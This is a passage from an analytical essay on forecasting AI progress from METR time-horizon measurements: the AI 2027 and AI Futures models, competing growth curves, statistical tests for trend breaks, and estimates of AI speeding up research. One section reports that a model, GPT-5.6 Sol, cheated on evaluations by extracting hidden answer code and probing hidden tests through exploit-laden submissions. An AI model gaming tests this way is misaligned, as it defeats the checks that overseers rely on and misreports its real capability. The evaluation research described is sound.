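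The first argument is sound if such an AI ever exists, but it doesn't establish when the bend begins. Lifland accepts that growth could conceivably stay exponential for another decade and then turn up sharply, but he thinks a gradual bend is more likely. The second argument can be used to estimate when the bend should appear, and his own estimate is later than the formula's. He compared the difficulty of doublings at different lengths without working out in advance what his answers would imply. He estimated that each doubling is about 7% easier than the one before between hours and weeks, and about 30% easier between weeks and years. He expects substantial acceleration to begin at horizons of weeks to months, and says that the formula bends too much at short horizons relative to long ones. If he is right, even a perfect record up to 2025 would have shown little sign of the bend.

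titotal raised a further difficulty in a reply to the forecasters. On the AI 2027 curve, the horizon goes from 1,000 years of work to 10,000 in about five weeks. Computing power and training data would barely change in that time, and the model counts AI's contribution to research separately, so it isn't clear what would cause the improvement. The argument from shared skills is the best answer available, but it explains why later doublings might be easier and not why they should take only days.

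Both sides agreed that the faster growth of 2024 and 2025 was weak evidence for a superexponential. A footnote in the *Response* shows how little a single new model could add to that evidence. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had an 80% horizon of 26 minutes, compared with 15 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Measured from the older model's release, this implies a doubling time of about 7 months. The footnote gives about 4 months, measured from the forecast's publication, when the simulation starts. It seems to use 3.2 months for the period from 1 April to 7 August, which is actually 4.2 months. Correcting this gives a doubling time of 5.3 months. The error matters less than the choice of starting date, since a difference of five weeks changes the estimate from about 7 months to about 5.

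### The case for judgement

titotal's broader complaint was that a model should have strong theoretical reasons behind it, or a good record against data, before anyone bases important decisions on it, and that this one had neither. titotal declined to offer an alternative forecast and recommended plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty.

The forecasters replied that people can't avoid relying on some forecast. Lifland's example is deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot at the start and pays off over a career. Somebody who ignores AI when deciding has in effect assumed it won't change legal work soon. He thinks an explicit model with guessed inputs is better than a guess about the final date, since other people can see the inputs and correct them. The forecasters also said there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively, and in December they added a disclaimer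 that the forecast relies heavily on intuition.

The episode supports Lifland's view that being explicit is valuable. titotal and Johnson could find the mistakes only because the forecasters had published their code and parameters. It also supports titotal's worry about how much the calculation added to the guesses. In April, Lifland's all-things-considered median was 2030, later than either of his models gave, because he expected that whatever they left out would mostly cause delay. After the corrections, the first method's median was within a few months of that guess.

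### The December 2025 model

At the end of December, Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues replaced both methods with one, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which has three stages. In the first, AI becomes able to replace a company's whole coding staff, a milestone called the automated coder. In the second, it matches the best human researchers at choosing and interpreting experiments. The third covers how fast it improves after that.

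The first stage still extrapolates METR's time horizon, but against effective compute instead of calendar time. Each doubling is easier than the last, taking d times as many orders of magnitude of effective compute, where d is a parameter. This is the earlier formula with d in place of 1 − a. The table shows how many orders of magnitude 16 doublings would take, roughly the number of doublings in Lifland's original forecast, as a multiple of those needed for the first doubling.

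| d | Cost of 16 doublings | Cost of an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8.1 | 10 |
| 0.92 | 9.2 | 12.5 |
| 0.95 | 11.2 | 20 |
| 1 (exponential) | 16 | never reached |

Lifland's median for d is 0.92. He chose it so that the curve would reach infinity at a finite amount of compute, roughly match the past data and roughly agree with his sense of how hard the doublings are. He rejected 0.7, the value his intuition gave for very long tasks, partly because it fits the past data badly. Since the past data helped to set d, a good fit to them can't count as a separate test of it. The model's designers also used the historical record to estimate how fast AI gets better at choosing experiments, based on how quickly it has moved through the human range on various other measures. But they say that only some of the parameters rest on data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

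With median values, the old time-horizon method had given January 2027 for a superhuman coder on the superexponential curve. The new model gives December 2031. The AI Futures Project breaks down the five years:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before the superhuman coder | about 2 years |
| Updated parameters, mostly for the time horizon | about 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | about 1 year |
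| Counting the computing power that experiments need | about 1 year |

Only about seven months of the shift came from new measurements of 80% horizons, which had grown more slowly than the old model's median parameters predicted. Nearly all the rest came from forecasters rethinking the model's structure and inputs. A back-test couldn't easily have prompted the largest change, because AI had contributed little to AI research during the years covered by the data.

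The growth curve still matters a great deal in the new model. When Kokotajlo reran it with a pure exponential and left his other settings alone, the automated coder was delayed by five years, from 2029 to 2034. In the old model, the same switch had delayed the superhuman coder by only 20 months. A likely reason is that AI sped up research so much in the old model that the last doublings went by quickly on either curve. In the new model, AI speeds up research less, and computing power and staff grow more slowly in later years, so each extra order of magnitude takes longer.

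Kokotajlo also tried an exponential with a doubling time of about four months, close to the recent pace, and got 2030. Switching between the long-run and recent doubling times therefore moved his date by almost as much as changing the curve did. He was unsure whether he should have kept his other assumptions fixed, because changing the slope might also require changing the horizon an automated coder needs, which he could imagine being anything from one month to 100 years.

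He preferred the superexponential on theoretical grounds but leaned against seeing the recent speedup as its beginning, because other benchmarks had sped up too and nobody expects those to grow toward infinity. More data would help, but he worried that METR would have almost stopped measuring time horizons by 2027, because longer tasks cost so much more to build and to time. Forecasters might then be unable to tell whether horizons were growing superexponentially or still exponentially.

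## Early 2026: several models fit the same data

In 2025, titotal drew two different upward-bending curves that both followed METR's data closely. A LessWrong post from February 2026, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four growth curves to results from METR's larger suite, and all four matched the results about equally well. One of the four reaches a time horizon of 125 years in 2029, while another almost never reaches a month.

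### Tasks as exam questions

METR estimates each AI model's time horizon before it fits the trend, and treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard. The post's author instead fitted everything at once using item response theory, which examiners have relied on since the 1960s. Two students can both get 60% on exams of very different difficulty, so the method gives each student an ability θ and each question a difficulty b. It also gives each question a discrimination a, which is how sharply the question separates strong students from weak ones. The chance of a correct answer is:

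p = sigmoid(a × (θ − b))

Here the AI models are the students and METR's tasks are the questions. To keep human working time as the scale, the author modeled a task's difficulty as rising linearly with the logarithm of its length, plus a random amount for each task. These random amounts turned out to be large. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long, so a ten-minute task can easily be as hard for AI as a typical 47-minute one, or as easy as a typical two-minute one.

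An AI model's ability is the growth curve's value at its release date, plus a random amount because models released on the same day can differ in ability. Since a task's difficulty rises with the logarithm of its length, the time horizon grows exponentially if ability rises in a straight line.

### Four curves and their dates

The table gives the average date at which each curve reaches two thresholds at 50% success, with 95% credible intervals in brackets. Each interval has a 95% probability of containing the true date, if the curve has the right shape. The author took the 125-year figure from discussions of the AI Futures Project's automated coder.

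| Curve for ability | Time horizon | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Exponential | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 to May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 to Oct 2033) |
| Quadratic | Superexponential | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 to Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 to Mar 2032) |
| Power law | Can bend either way | Jan 2028 (May 2027 to Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 to Jan 2033) |
| Saturating | Levels off | Almost never | Almost never |

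The quadratic reaches the one-month threshold ten months before the straight line does, and the 125-year threshold 31 months before. Going from the first threshold to the second takes 46 months on the straight line and 25 months on the quadratic.

These dates aren't directly comparable with METR's forecast for a one-month horizon. METR counts a month as 167 working hours, while the post appears to use a calendar month of about 730 hours. On the straight line, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months. Starting from GPT-5.2's horizon of about six hours in December 2025, it would reach 167 hours in about September 2027 and 730 hours in about June 2028. The later date is much closer to the post's. Using working hours would make the straight line's dates about nine months earlier.

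The author compared the curves with a leave-one-out score. It estimates the probability that a model fitted to all the other results would have given each result, then adds up the logarithms of those probabilities. The best and worst curves differ by about 6 points. With 228 tasks and more than a dozen AI models, the total probably covers well over 1,000 results, so the best curve gave a typical result a probability less than 1% higher than the worst curve did. The curves also have the same Brier score (the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the result), 0.067. Always predicting 50% would score 0.25.

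The small gap between the curves' leave-one-out scores is weaker evidence than it looks, because leaving out one result at a time hardly tests a growth curve. If the held-out result is GPT-5's attempt at one task, the fit still includes GPT-5's attempts at all the others, which determine its estimated ability quite closely whichever curve is used. The growth curve matters most for AI models with no results at all, so holding out every model released after a cut-off date would be a far more informative back-test. The four curves might do equally well on that test too, but we can't tell that from the leave-one-out scores.

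### Why the date of a singularity stayed where it started

The author also tried a curve on which the horizon becomes infinite at a finite date, as it does on the AI 2027 curve. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which gives each possible date a probability before the data are considered. It then multiplies each probability by how well that date explains the data and rescales the results to get the posterior. Here the posterior was almost the same as the prior, because every plausible date explained the data about equally well.

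A simple curve of this kind shows how that can be:

h = A / (T − date)^k

The horizon h becomes infinite at date T. With suitable choices of A and k, a curve with T at the start of 2030 and another with T at the start of 2040 can have the same horizon and the same doubling time of 4.3 months in September 2024, the average release date in the data. Their horizons then differ by only about a quarter at GPT-4's release in March 2023 and at GPT-5.2's in December 2025. METR's error bars have usually been about a factor of two in each direction, which is too wide to tell the curves apart. Yet the 2030 curve reaches a 125-year horizon about two years before the 2040 curve.

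### METR's reply and the longer record

A METR researcher replied that METR has data going back to GPT-2 in 2019, and guessed that a straight line and a power law with a slight upward bend would fit the whole period best. The suggestion was reasonable because a longer record should rule out some shapes.

When the post's author added the older models and fitted the curves again, the gap between the best and worst scores shrank to about 3 points. The longer record has a kink around the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and single smooth curves fit it poorly. Korenblit, a data science student who extended the analysis, tried a line with a bend in early 2024 and found it only marginally better than a straight one. The METR researcher may still be right about the straight line, but the scores are too close to rank the curves. The post's author thinks it is probably better to leave the older models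 out.

The power law fitted to the newer data was superexponential, so among power laws the data favour an upward bend. But the saturating curve, which eventually bends the other way, scores about as well. The evidence for an upward bend therefore depends on which family of curves the forecaster starts with.

### What counts as 80% success

Differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length barely affect the 50% horizon, but they can change the 80% horizon a lot. Suppose that β = 1 in METR's formula, that half of all tasks are as hard as typical tasks four times as long, and that the other half are as easy as typical tasks a quarter as long. On tasks as long as its 50% horizon, a model succeeds at 20% of the hard half and 80% of the easy half, which averages 50%. On tasks a quarter as long, it succeeds at 50% and 94%, an average of 72%. Its 80% horizon is a seventh of its 50% horizon,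 whereas it would be a quarter if tasks of the same length were equally hard.

The author argued that METR's 80% figures describe tasks of typical difficulty and overstate performance on a randomly chosen task roughly tenfold. METR researchers replied that their curve is fitted to all the tasks at each length, hard and easy, so it already averages over them to some extent. The author then withdrew the description of METR's method but kept the lower estimates.

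For Claude Opus 4.5, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes. The post's model gives about 110 minutes for tasks of typical difficulty and about 5 minutes for a random task. Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had built a similar Bayesian model. He agreed that a random task is the right one to consider, but his results for recent models were about twice METR's. He suspected the difference came from tasks whose human times METR had only estimated. The post's model treats errors in those estimates as real differences in difficulty, which makes success on a random task look less reliable.

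This large disagreement about the level of the horizon affects the 125-year date less than the choice of model does. Switching from a typical task to a random one delays the 80% dates by 20 months under the straight line and by 10 or 11 months under the quadratic. Choosing the quadratic over the straight line moves the 125-year date by more than 20 months.

### A ceiling in the same data

METR rejects a levelling-off trend partly because it has seen no sign that growth in the time horizon is slowing. In the same month as the Bayesian post, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, disputed this. They took METR's results for 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted an S-shaped curve:

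h = γ × sigmoid(δ₁ × date + δ₂)

Here γ is the ceiling, and δ₁ and δ₂ set the curve's steepness and timing. METR had concluded that the inflection point of such a curve, where growth in minutes per month begins to slow, was far in the future. Ge and colleagues put it at 6 June 2025. Their curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. If they measured horizons in minutes, as seems likely from the size of these numbers, the typical errors are about 5 and 18 minutes.

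The comparison depends heavily on measuring errors in minutes. A curve that misses GPT-5's 138-minute horizon by 10% adds 190 to the total squared error. GPT-2's horizon was two seconds, so a curve that makes it 100 times too long adds only 11. METR fitted its line by minimising errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so a tenfold miss counts the same in 2019 as in 2025. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two fits have different aims, that their curve has an extra parameter, and that they scored every curve on the data used to fit it.

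In a rough reconstruction, an S-curve with its inflection on 6 June 2025 that passes through the original scores of Claude 3.7 Sonnet (56 minutes) and GPT-5 (138 minutes) has a ceiling of about 3.5 hours. It gives GPT-4 a horizon of about 4 seconds, while METR had measured 5.4 minutes. That error is small in minutes, but the estimate is too low by a factor of about 80. The curve's doubling time is 69 days in the early years and 138 days at the inflection, because any curve of this form grows fastest, in percentage terms, at the start. METR's measurements show slower growth in the early years and faster growth since 2024, so the simple S-curve fits the recent models well and the earlier ones badly.

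Ge and colleagues' other model is more plausible. It treats a model's horizon as the product of its base ability and its reasoning, meaning the gain from training it to work through a problem before answering:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base and reasoning each follow an S-curve over time, and reasoning is zero for models without reasoning training. On this account, the base reached its inflection point in November 2024, just after the first reasoning models arrived, and reasoning would reach its own in June 2026. Growth looked exponential because a new technology took off as an older one levelled off. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points grows exponentially at first, then more slowly as each technology levels off, and finally stops. With three technologies, growth drops to about two thirds of its original rate, then to one third,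 then to zero. More breakthroughs on the scale of reasoning would keep growth going.

Their error table is little help in deciding whether the parts of this model should be S-curves or exponentials. The mean squared error is 204 with S-curves and 2,875 with exponentials. But the exponential version becomes METR's curve if γ₂ is close to zero, and METR's curve had an error of 340. A more flexible model can't fit worse than its special case if both are fitted to minimise the same error, so the 2,875 must come from the different fitting method.

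### How the ceiling has fared

Seven weeks before the paper's date, METR had published a measurement above the simple S-curve's reconstructed ceiling of 3.5 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the original suite. However, the 95% interval began at 1 hour 49 minutes, so the measurement could not rule out that ceiling.

Later models were measured on a different task suite. If the new tasks raise the ceiling as much as they raised GPT-5's horizon, the ceiling becomes about 5.5 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 12 hours, but its interval starts at about 5, below that ceiling, so its score doesn't settle whether the ceiling is right either.

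The two-part model stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, so both were far too low for Opus 4.6 in February, and that result can't be used to distinguish between them. A proper test needs AI models released after July. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, can finish tasks that take people about a work week. Extrapolating from Claude 3.7 Sonnet with METR's 207-day doubling time gives a horizon of 6.4 hours for that date, so a 40-hour horizon would be about six times the exponential forecast and even further above a plateau. Newsroom America also reports that METR's November update still found exponential improvement on tasks with automatically checkable answers.

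Both accounts are second-hand, and METR had changed its tasks again, but a plateau beginning in mid-2026 now looks unlikely for this kind of work. Ge and colleagues had said they weren't offering a rigorous forecast and that continued exponential growth was plausible. They wanted to show that the exponential forecasts were fragile, and the later results support this, although those forecasts turned out to be too low rather than too high.

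### Eleven other curves for the same test results

Everyone in these arguments about growth curves started from METR's test results. In its March 2026 note, METR asked how much the time horizons themselves depend on the curve used to calculate them from successes and failures.

The standard logistic sigmoid overestimates success on very easy tasks. For a model with a 12-hour horizon and β = 1, it predicts 99.9% success on a 40-second task. Real models fail such tasks more often, and because the fitting method heavily penalises failures where the curve predicts near-certain success, a few are enough to flatten the whole curve. A flatter curve has a longer 50% horizon and a shorter 80% one. The mistake METR had corrected that month, a penalty on steep curves, had also made the curves too flat.

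METR demonstrated the problem by changing all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Although this is strictly better performance, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours.

METR then tried eleven alternatives:

- A logistic curve with one slope shared by all AI models, instead of a separate slope for each.
- A logistic curve with a ceiling of 99.5%, which always leaves some chance of failure, and a version of it that allows repeated attempts at a task to succeed or fail together.
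- A Cauchy curve, which approaches 0% and 100% much more slowly. Matched to the logistic at the 50% and 80% horizons, it predicts about 95% success on the 40-second task.
- A Weibull curve, borrowed from survival analysis, which treats failure as a death that can come at any point during the task.
- Logistic and Cauchy curves fitted by squared error, which penalises confident mistakes less.
- Four methods that assume no particular formula, the simplest being the average success rate on all tasks within a factor of two in length.

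For Opus 4.6, the reasonable versions give estimates that differ by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and about 2 at 80%. The estimates for most other models differ by less.

To compare the curves, METR removed one family of tasks at a time, refitted each AI model's curve without it, and predicted that model's results on the missing family. The logistic with a shared slope predicted best by both squared error and likelihood. Estimating a slope for each model apparently adds more noise than information. METR's figures imply that using the shared slope reduces Opus 4.6's horizon by about 30%, to about 8 hours 20 minutes. The test can't show which curve is right beyond the suite's 30-hour limit.

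For Opus 4.6 the choice of tasks matters just as much, since using only the private ones cuts its horizon by 40%.

### Errors in the length of tasks

METR also measured how noisy its task lengths are, using tasks that several people had completed or that had both an estimated and a measured time. About 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four.

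Such errors probably inflate the longest recorded times, so METR tested the effect of capping all task lengths at eight hours. The cap lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10% to 15%. Some horizons still exceeded eight hours, so a few tasks with greatly overestimated lengths can't be the main reason for the long horizons.

Its other correction, which adds noise to the task lengths and extrapolates back to zero noise, lowers Opus 4.6's horizon more. It also brings the curves closer together, with the standard logistic, the shared slope, the 99.5% ceiling and the Weibull all giving horizons between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes. Some of the disagreement between curves may therefore come from noisy task lengths. But METR can't rule out a true reduction in the horizon of anywhere from 0% to 60%.

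The correction assumes that the errors follow a log-normal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Korenblit checked this against the times of people who had done the same task, and found that extreme times were more common than they would be under a log-normal distribution. A distribution with heavier tails scored 67 points better on the leave-one-out measure. The 6-point gap between the growth curves is much smaller, although the two comparisons use different data.

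These choices also affect the growth rate. The table keeps Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon fixed at 60 minutes and varies only METR's method for measuring Opus 4.6, which was released 346 days later.

| Measurement of Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11 h 59 min | 97 days |
| Shared slope | about 8 h 20 min | 113 days |
| Corrected for noisy task lengths | 7 h 38 min | 118 days |
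| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | 122 days |
| Private tasks, corrected for noise | 5 h 20 min | 143 days |

On the standard measurement, growth sped up after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while on the measurement in the bottom row it continued at the rate Kwa and colleagues had found for models from 2024 onwards. Forecasters who fit growth curves only to the standard horizons are choosing the standard measurement over the other, usually without saying so.

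### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

The choice of curve or tasks doesn't change the results themselves, but in June 2026 METR (2026) reported a case in which it was unclear what counted as a success. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its usual scaffold. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy. On one task Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and elsewhere it built exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

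METR calculated the horizon in three ways. The doubling times below run from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes to the date of METR's report.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard) | 11.3 h | 5 to 40 h | 139 days |
| Attempts discarded | 71 h | 13 to 11,400 h | 79 days |
| Success | over 270 h | none given | 60 days or less |

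The longest horizons had not grown at all since Opus 4.6 in February if cheating counts as failure, but had doubled more than four times if it counts as success. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative to METR, so it is not a neutral compromise. The top of the resulting interval is nearly 900 times the bottom.

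Counting cheating as failure is sensible for judging whether a model does what the task asks, but it may understate what the model can do, since a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. METR considers none of the three values robust. It used benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other models. That is a reasonable way to assess a single model, but using the conclusion as evidence that the trend had continued would be circular.

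### Where the curves separate

Growth curves that agree on the past differ most at the latest dates, so the newest models should be the most useful for telling them apart. But METR measures those models least well, because they solve many of its longest tasks and so provide little evidence of their limits. The post *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* makes this complaint about Opus 4.6. METR's interval for that model is so wide that it could be a year ahead of the trend or not ahead at all.

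The February reanalysis suggests how long it could remain hard to tell the curves apart. Its quadratic curve reaches a time horizon of one month in November 2027, and the straight line gets there ten months later. At 4.3 months per doubling, the two horizons forecast for November 2027 differ by a factor of five. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 spans a factor of 13, so a single measurement that imprecise couldn't distinguish the curves even then. Measuring several AI models would help less than one might expect, since they would all attempt the same tasks.

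Some forecasts change greatly depending on the shape of the trend they assume. In its January 2026 note, METR points out that the AI Futures Project's date for an automated coder can move between 2028 and 2050 depending on how much easier each doubling is than the last, and that there is little data on this.

Longer tasks, like those in METR's November update, would narrow the intervals but make new results harder to compare with old ones. To tell a bend in the trend from a change in the tasks, METR would have to run older models on the new suite too, but those models fail nearly all of the long tasks.

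## 2024 to 2026: whether the trend changed, and why

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that time horizons doubled every 196.5 days if the fit starts in 2019, 130.8 days if it starts in 2023, and 88.6 days if it starts in 2024. The table extends each rate for two years from a horizon of six hours, about the horizon of GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

| Fit starts in | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon after two years |
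|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6x | 79 hours |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9x | 288 hours |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 17x | 1,820 hours |

Depending on the starting year, the forecast is two weeks, seven weeks or eleven months of working time, a 23-fold range. METR's later correction to the horizons of recent models would probably lengthen the shortest doubling time by only a few days.

All three fits include the models from 2024 and 2025, so the longest one averages the recent pace with the slower years before it. A fit over a shorter window reflects a change sooner but is noisier. If n models are evenly spaced over a period of length L and scatter around the line by σ, the standard error of the slope is roughly σ√12 / (L√n). Cutting the window to a third divides both L and n by three, which makes the standard error about five times as large. The actual increase is smaller because developers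 have released more models in recent years.

### Testing for a bend

The usual test for a structural break in a trend fits a line with a bend in it:

log h = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − τ)

Here t is the release date and τ is the date of the break. The slope is b before the break and b + c afterwards, so the question is whether c is further from zero than chance would explain.

A line with a bend can't fit worse than a straight one, so forecasters penalise the extra parameters. One common penalty is the Bayesian information criterion, where a lower value is better:

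BIC = n × ln(RSS / n) + k × ln n

RSS is the sum of the squared misses and k is the number of parameters. With 16 models, a line with a bend at a date fixed in advance has to cut RSS by 16% to beat the straight line, or by 29% if the date is also estimated from the data.

A standard test for a change in trend can be too lenient if the forecaster tries many dates, because each date adds another chance of a false alarm. If the candidate dates amount to five independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23%. The econometrician Donald Andrews published corrected thresholds in 1993. For a change in one coefficient, the standard test statistic has to exceed 3.84 if the tester named the date beforehand, but nearly 9 if the tester picked the best date from the middle 70% of the record. His figures apply to series without a trend. A bend in a trend needs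 its own threshold, which is also higher when the tester picks the date from the data.

The search for a trend break in AI forecasting is also wider than the formula accounts for. People started looking for an acceleration because recent models looked strong (o3, for instance, lay well above METR's original trend line), and they could choose among several measures as well as several break dates. The best remedy is to fix the break date and check whether later models follow the steeper line. On the time horizon measure they did, and Claude Opus 4.6 came out above the projection from even the faster of the two rates in METR's original paper. A speed-up around 2024 is therefore much better supported than when METR first suggested it.

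### Other measures of the speed-up

Epoch AI found a similar acceleration in its Capabilities Index. It fitted a two-part line to the best score over time and found that growth sped up by about 90% in April 2024, from 8 points a year to roughly 15. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart on this scale, a gap that takes 16 months to cross at the faster rate and 30 months at the slower one. Epoch's later estimate, which starts five months later and adds nine months of data, is nearly the same, at 14 points a year from September 2024 to September 2026.

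Epoch AI also compared several growth curves on four measures of capability. On three of them, the best fit was two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast. This approach doesn't require searching for the best break date, because a model's training determines which line it belongs to. But several other upward-bending curves also fit well on each measure, so Epoch couldn't determine the growth rate precisely.

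The fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. That could be noise, or progress may have sped up mainly on the kinds of task developers train for. Capability does vary by domain. METR (2026) found that horizons for mathematics were close to those for software, but horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, first estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. It then shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, which raised the implied growth from 2.8x to 5.9x a year. By the time it published *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), new models had exceeded even the faster trend.

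I would be wrong to count these as separate confirmations, though.

The measures cover many of the same models from the same few developers, so a single change in how those developers train their models would show up in every measure.

### The causes changed during the record

Until about 2023, much of the progress came from larger pretraining runs, in which a model learns to predict text. From late 2024, developers relied more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching answers that a program can check. Models also began to use far more computing power while answering (inference compute). Epoch notes that these changes came within a few months of each other, which makes their effects hard to separate.

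The causes can run out at different times. Suppose a developer uses 1% as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, and the ratio grows tenfold a year. After two years the two are equal. From then on, the computing power used for reinforcement learning can't keep growing much faster than the developer's total computing power, so this source of progress slows even if the method works as well as before.

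*METR Time Horizons* describes three scenarios: a doubling time of 7 months, one of 3.5 months, and a return from the faster rate to the slower one by the end of 2026. Starting from six hours in January 2026, the horizon would reach about 65, 700 and 210 hours, respectively, two years later. Even a temporary speed-up has a lasting effect, because each month at double speed brings all later milestones forward by a month.

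AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* suggests that few people were working on long tasks in 2020, and that companies later began deliberately training models for them. This would explain the faster growth, but not how long it will last.

If the inference cost of a task grows faster than the horizon, the gains will eventually become too expensive to use. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues for the view in its title, and one of its readers suggests comparing the two doubling times. If horizons double every four months and costs every eight, the AI's cost relative to a person's halves every eight months, and the trend can continue.

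Claude Mythos, which Anthropic released about two months after Opus 4.6, looked like a further acceleration. Todd cautions in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos is a single data point and may reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic can't keep repeating.

### Why a good hindcast can fail

Robert Lucas described this problem in economics in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), arguing that the relationships in an economic model depend on how people behave under current policy. A government might see that unemployment has been low when inflation was high, and try to lower unemployment by raising inflation. But once people expect the higher inflation, they bargain for higher wages and the old relationship no longer holds. A model that described the past correctly would therefore be a poor guide to the effects of the new policy.

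AI developers also change their behaviour. A forecast based on how scores changed with computing power before 2024 assumes that developers will keep using that power in the same way.

Suppose training compute grows 4x a year and time horizons grow 3.4x. A model that uses only compute will fit the horizon as compute to the power 0.88, and its hindcast will look excellent. Better training methods caused part of the growth in horizons, but they improved in step with compute, so the fitted exponent includes their effect. If horizons then start growing 17x a year while compute still grows 4x, the model will still forecast 3.4x, and its error will multiply by five every year. Back-tests on the earlier years could not have revealed the mistake, because compute and training methods had always improved together.

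Michael Clements and David Hendry found that shifts in a series' average level or growth rate cause much of the failure in economic forecasts. After such a shift, a crude rule that adapts quickly can forecast better than a model that includes the right causes. In the invented series at the start, horizons doubled each year until year 4 and then tripled each year. A straight line fitted up to year 5 forecast 89 minutes for year 6. The rule "repeat last year's growth" would have given the correct value of 144 minutes, although it would have missed year 5 like every other method.

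Accuracy of this kind is weak evidence about causes, and the crude rule is also sensitive to noise. If two horizons each have independent errors of about a factor of two, the growth between them is uncertain by a factor of about 2.7 in either direction. METR's errors are partly shared between models, which reduces this uncertainty somewhat, but a single measurement that is too high by chance could still look like a break in the trend.

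### Slower growth in compute, more help from AI

Forecasters expect one of the causes, growth in spending on computing power, to weaken, because spending can't grow several-fold a year forever. They expect another, the use of AI in research, to strengthen, because AI is doing more of the work.

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker model the first change. They assume that finding better methods requires computing power for experiments, and derive that horizon growth should be proportional to compute growth. For example, if horizons double every 4.3 months while compute grows 4.5x a year, and compute growth then drops to 2x, the doubling time becomes 9.3 months. With OpenAI's projected compute, a one-month horizon at 80% success arrives seven years later than on a simple extrapolation. In the AI Futures Project's original forecast, a compute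 slowdown was a smaller concern, because diminishing returns began only when compute growth slowed in 2029.

The proportional model rules out by assumption the possibility that AI speeds up research without more computing power. A simple way to include that feedback is:

pace = g × e^((k − r) × S)

S is the capability gained so far, and g is the pace at the start. The parameter k measures how much each gain in capability speeds up research, and r measures how much harder each gain makes the next one to find. Progress accelerates if k is larger than r and slows if k is smaller. Data from before AI helped much with research provide little evidence about k.

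Some evidence comes from Anthropic, which reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) calculates from this that a researcher's effective output more than doubled, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. He notes that others at METR disagree.

The effect of extra code on output depends on how coding combines with other work. One standard formula is output = code^s × other work^(1 − s), where s is coding's share. With other work unchanged, eight times as much code multiplies output by 2.8 if s is a half and by 2 if it is a third. The company's progress rises by less, because experiments also need computing power. If researchers' output has a share of one half in a similar formula for progress, multiplying that output by 2.8 multiplies progress by only 1.7.

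Direct measurements of how much AI helps are poor. When METR (2026) repeated a trial comparing developers with and without AI tools, more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The trial probably lost the people who gained most, so METR considers its result unreliable. In a METR (2026) survey, respondents reported a median gain of 1.4x to 2x in the value of their work and a gain of 3x in speed. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value, possibly because they knew that such impressions had been far from measured productivity in the past.

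### METR's study of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined AI's effect on research from inside Anthropic. They had the company's benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training compute and staffing, and about 15 interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3x or 3x. That range is a judgement, separate from the statistical interval around the benchmark trend.

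The benchmark trend uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. The estimates below compare the pace since October 2025 with the earlier pace. Most come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and the 1.7x estimate comes from the technical report for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model.

| Basis of the estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 report, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7x |
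| METR, with those models | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4x |
| METR, range across choices of analysis | 1.1x to 2.9x |

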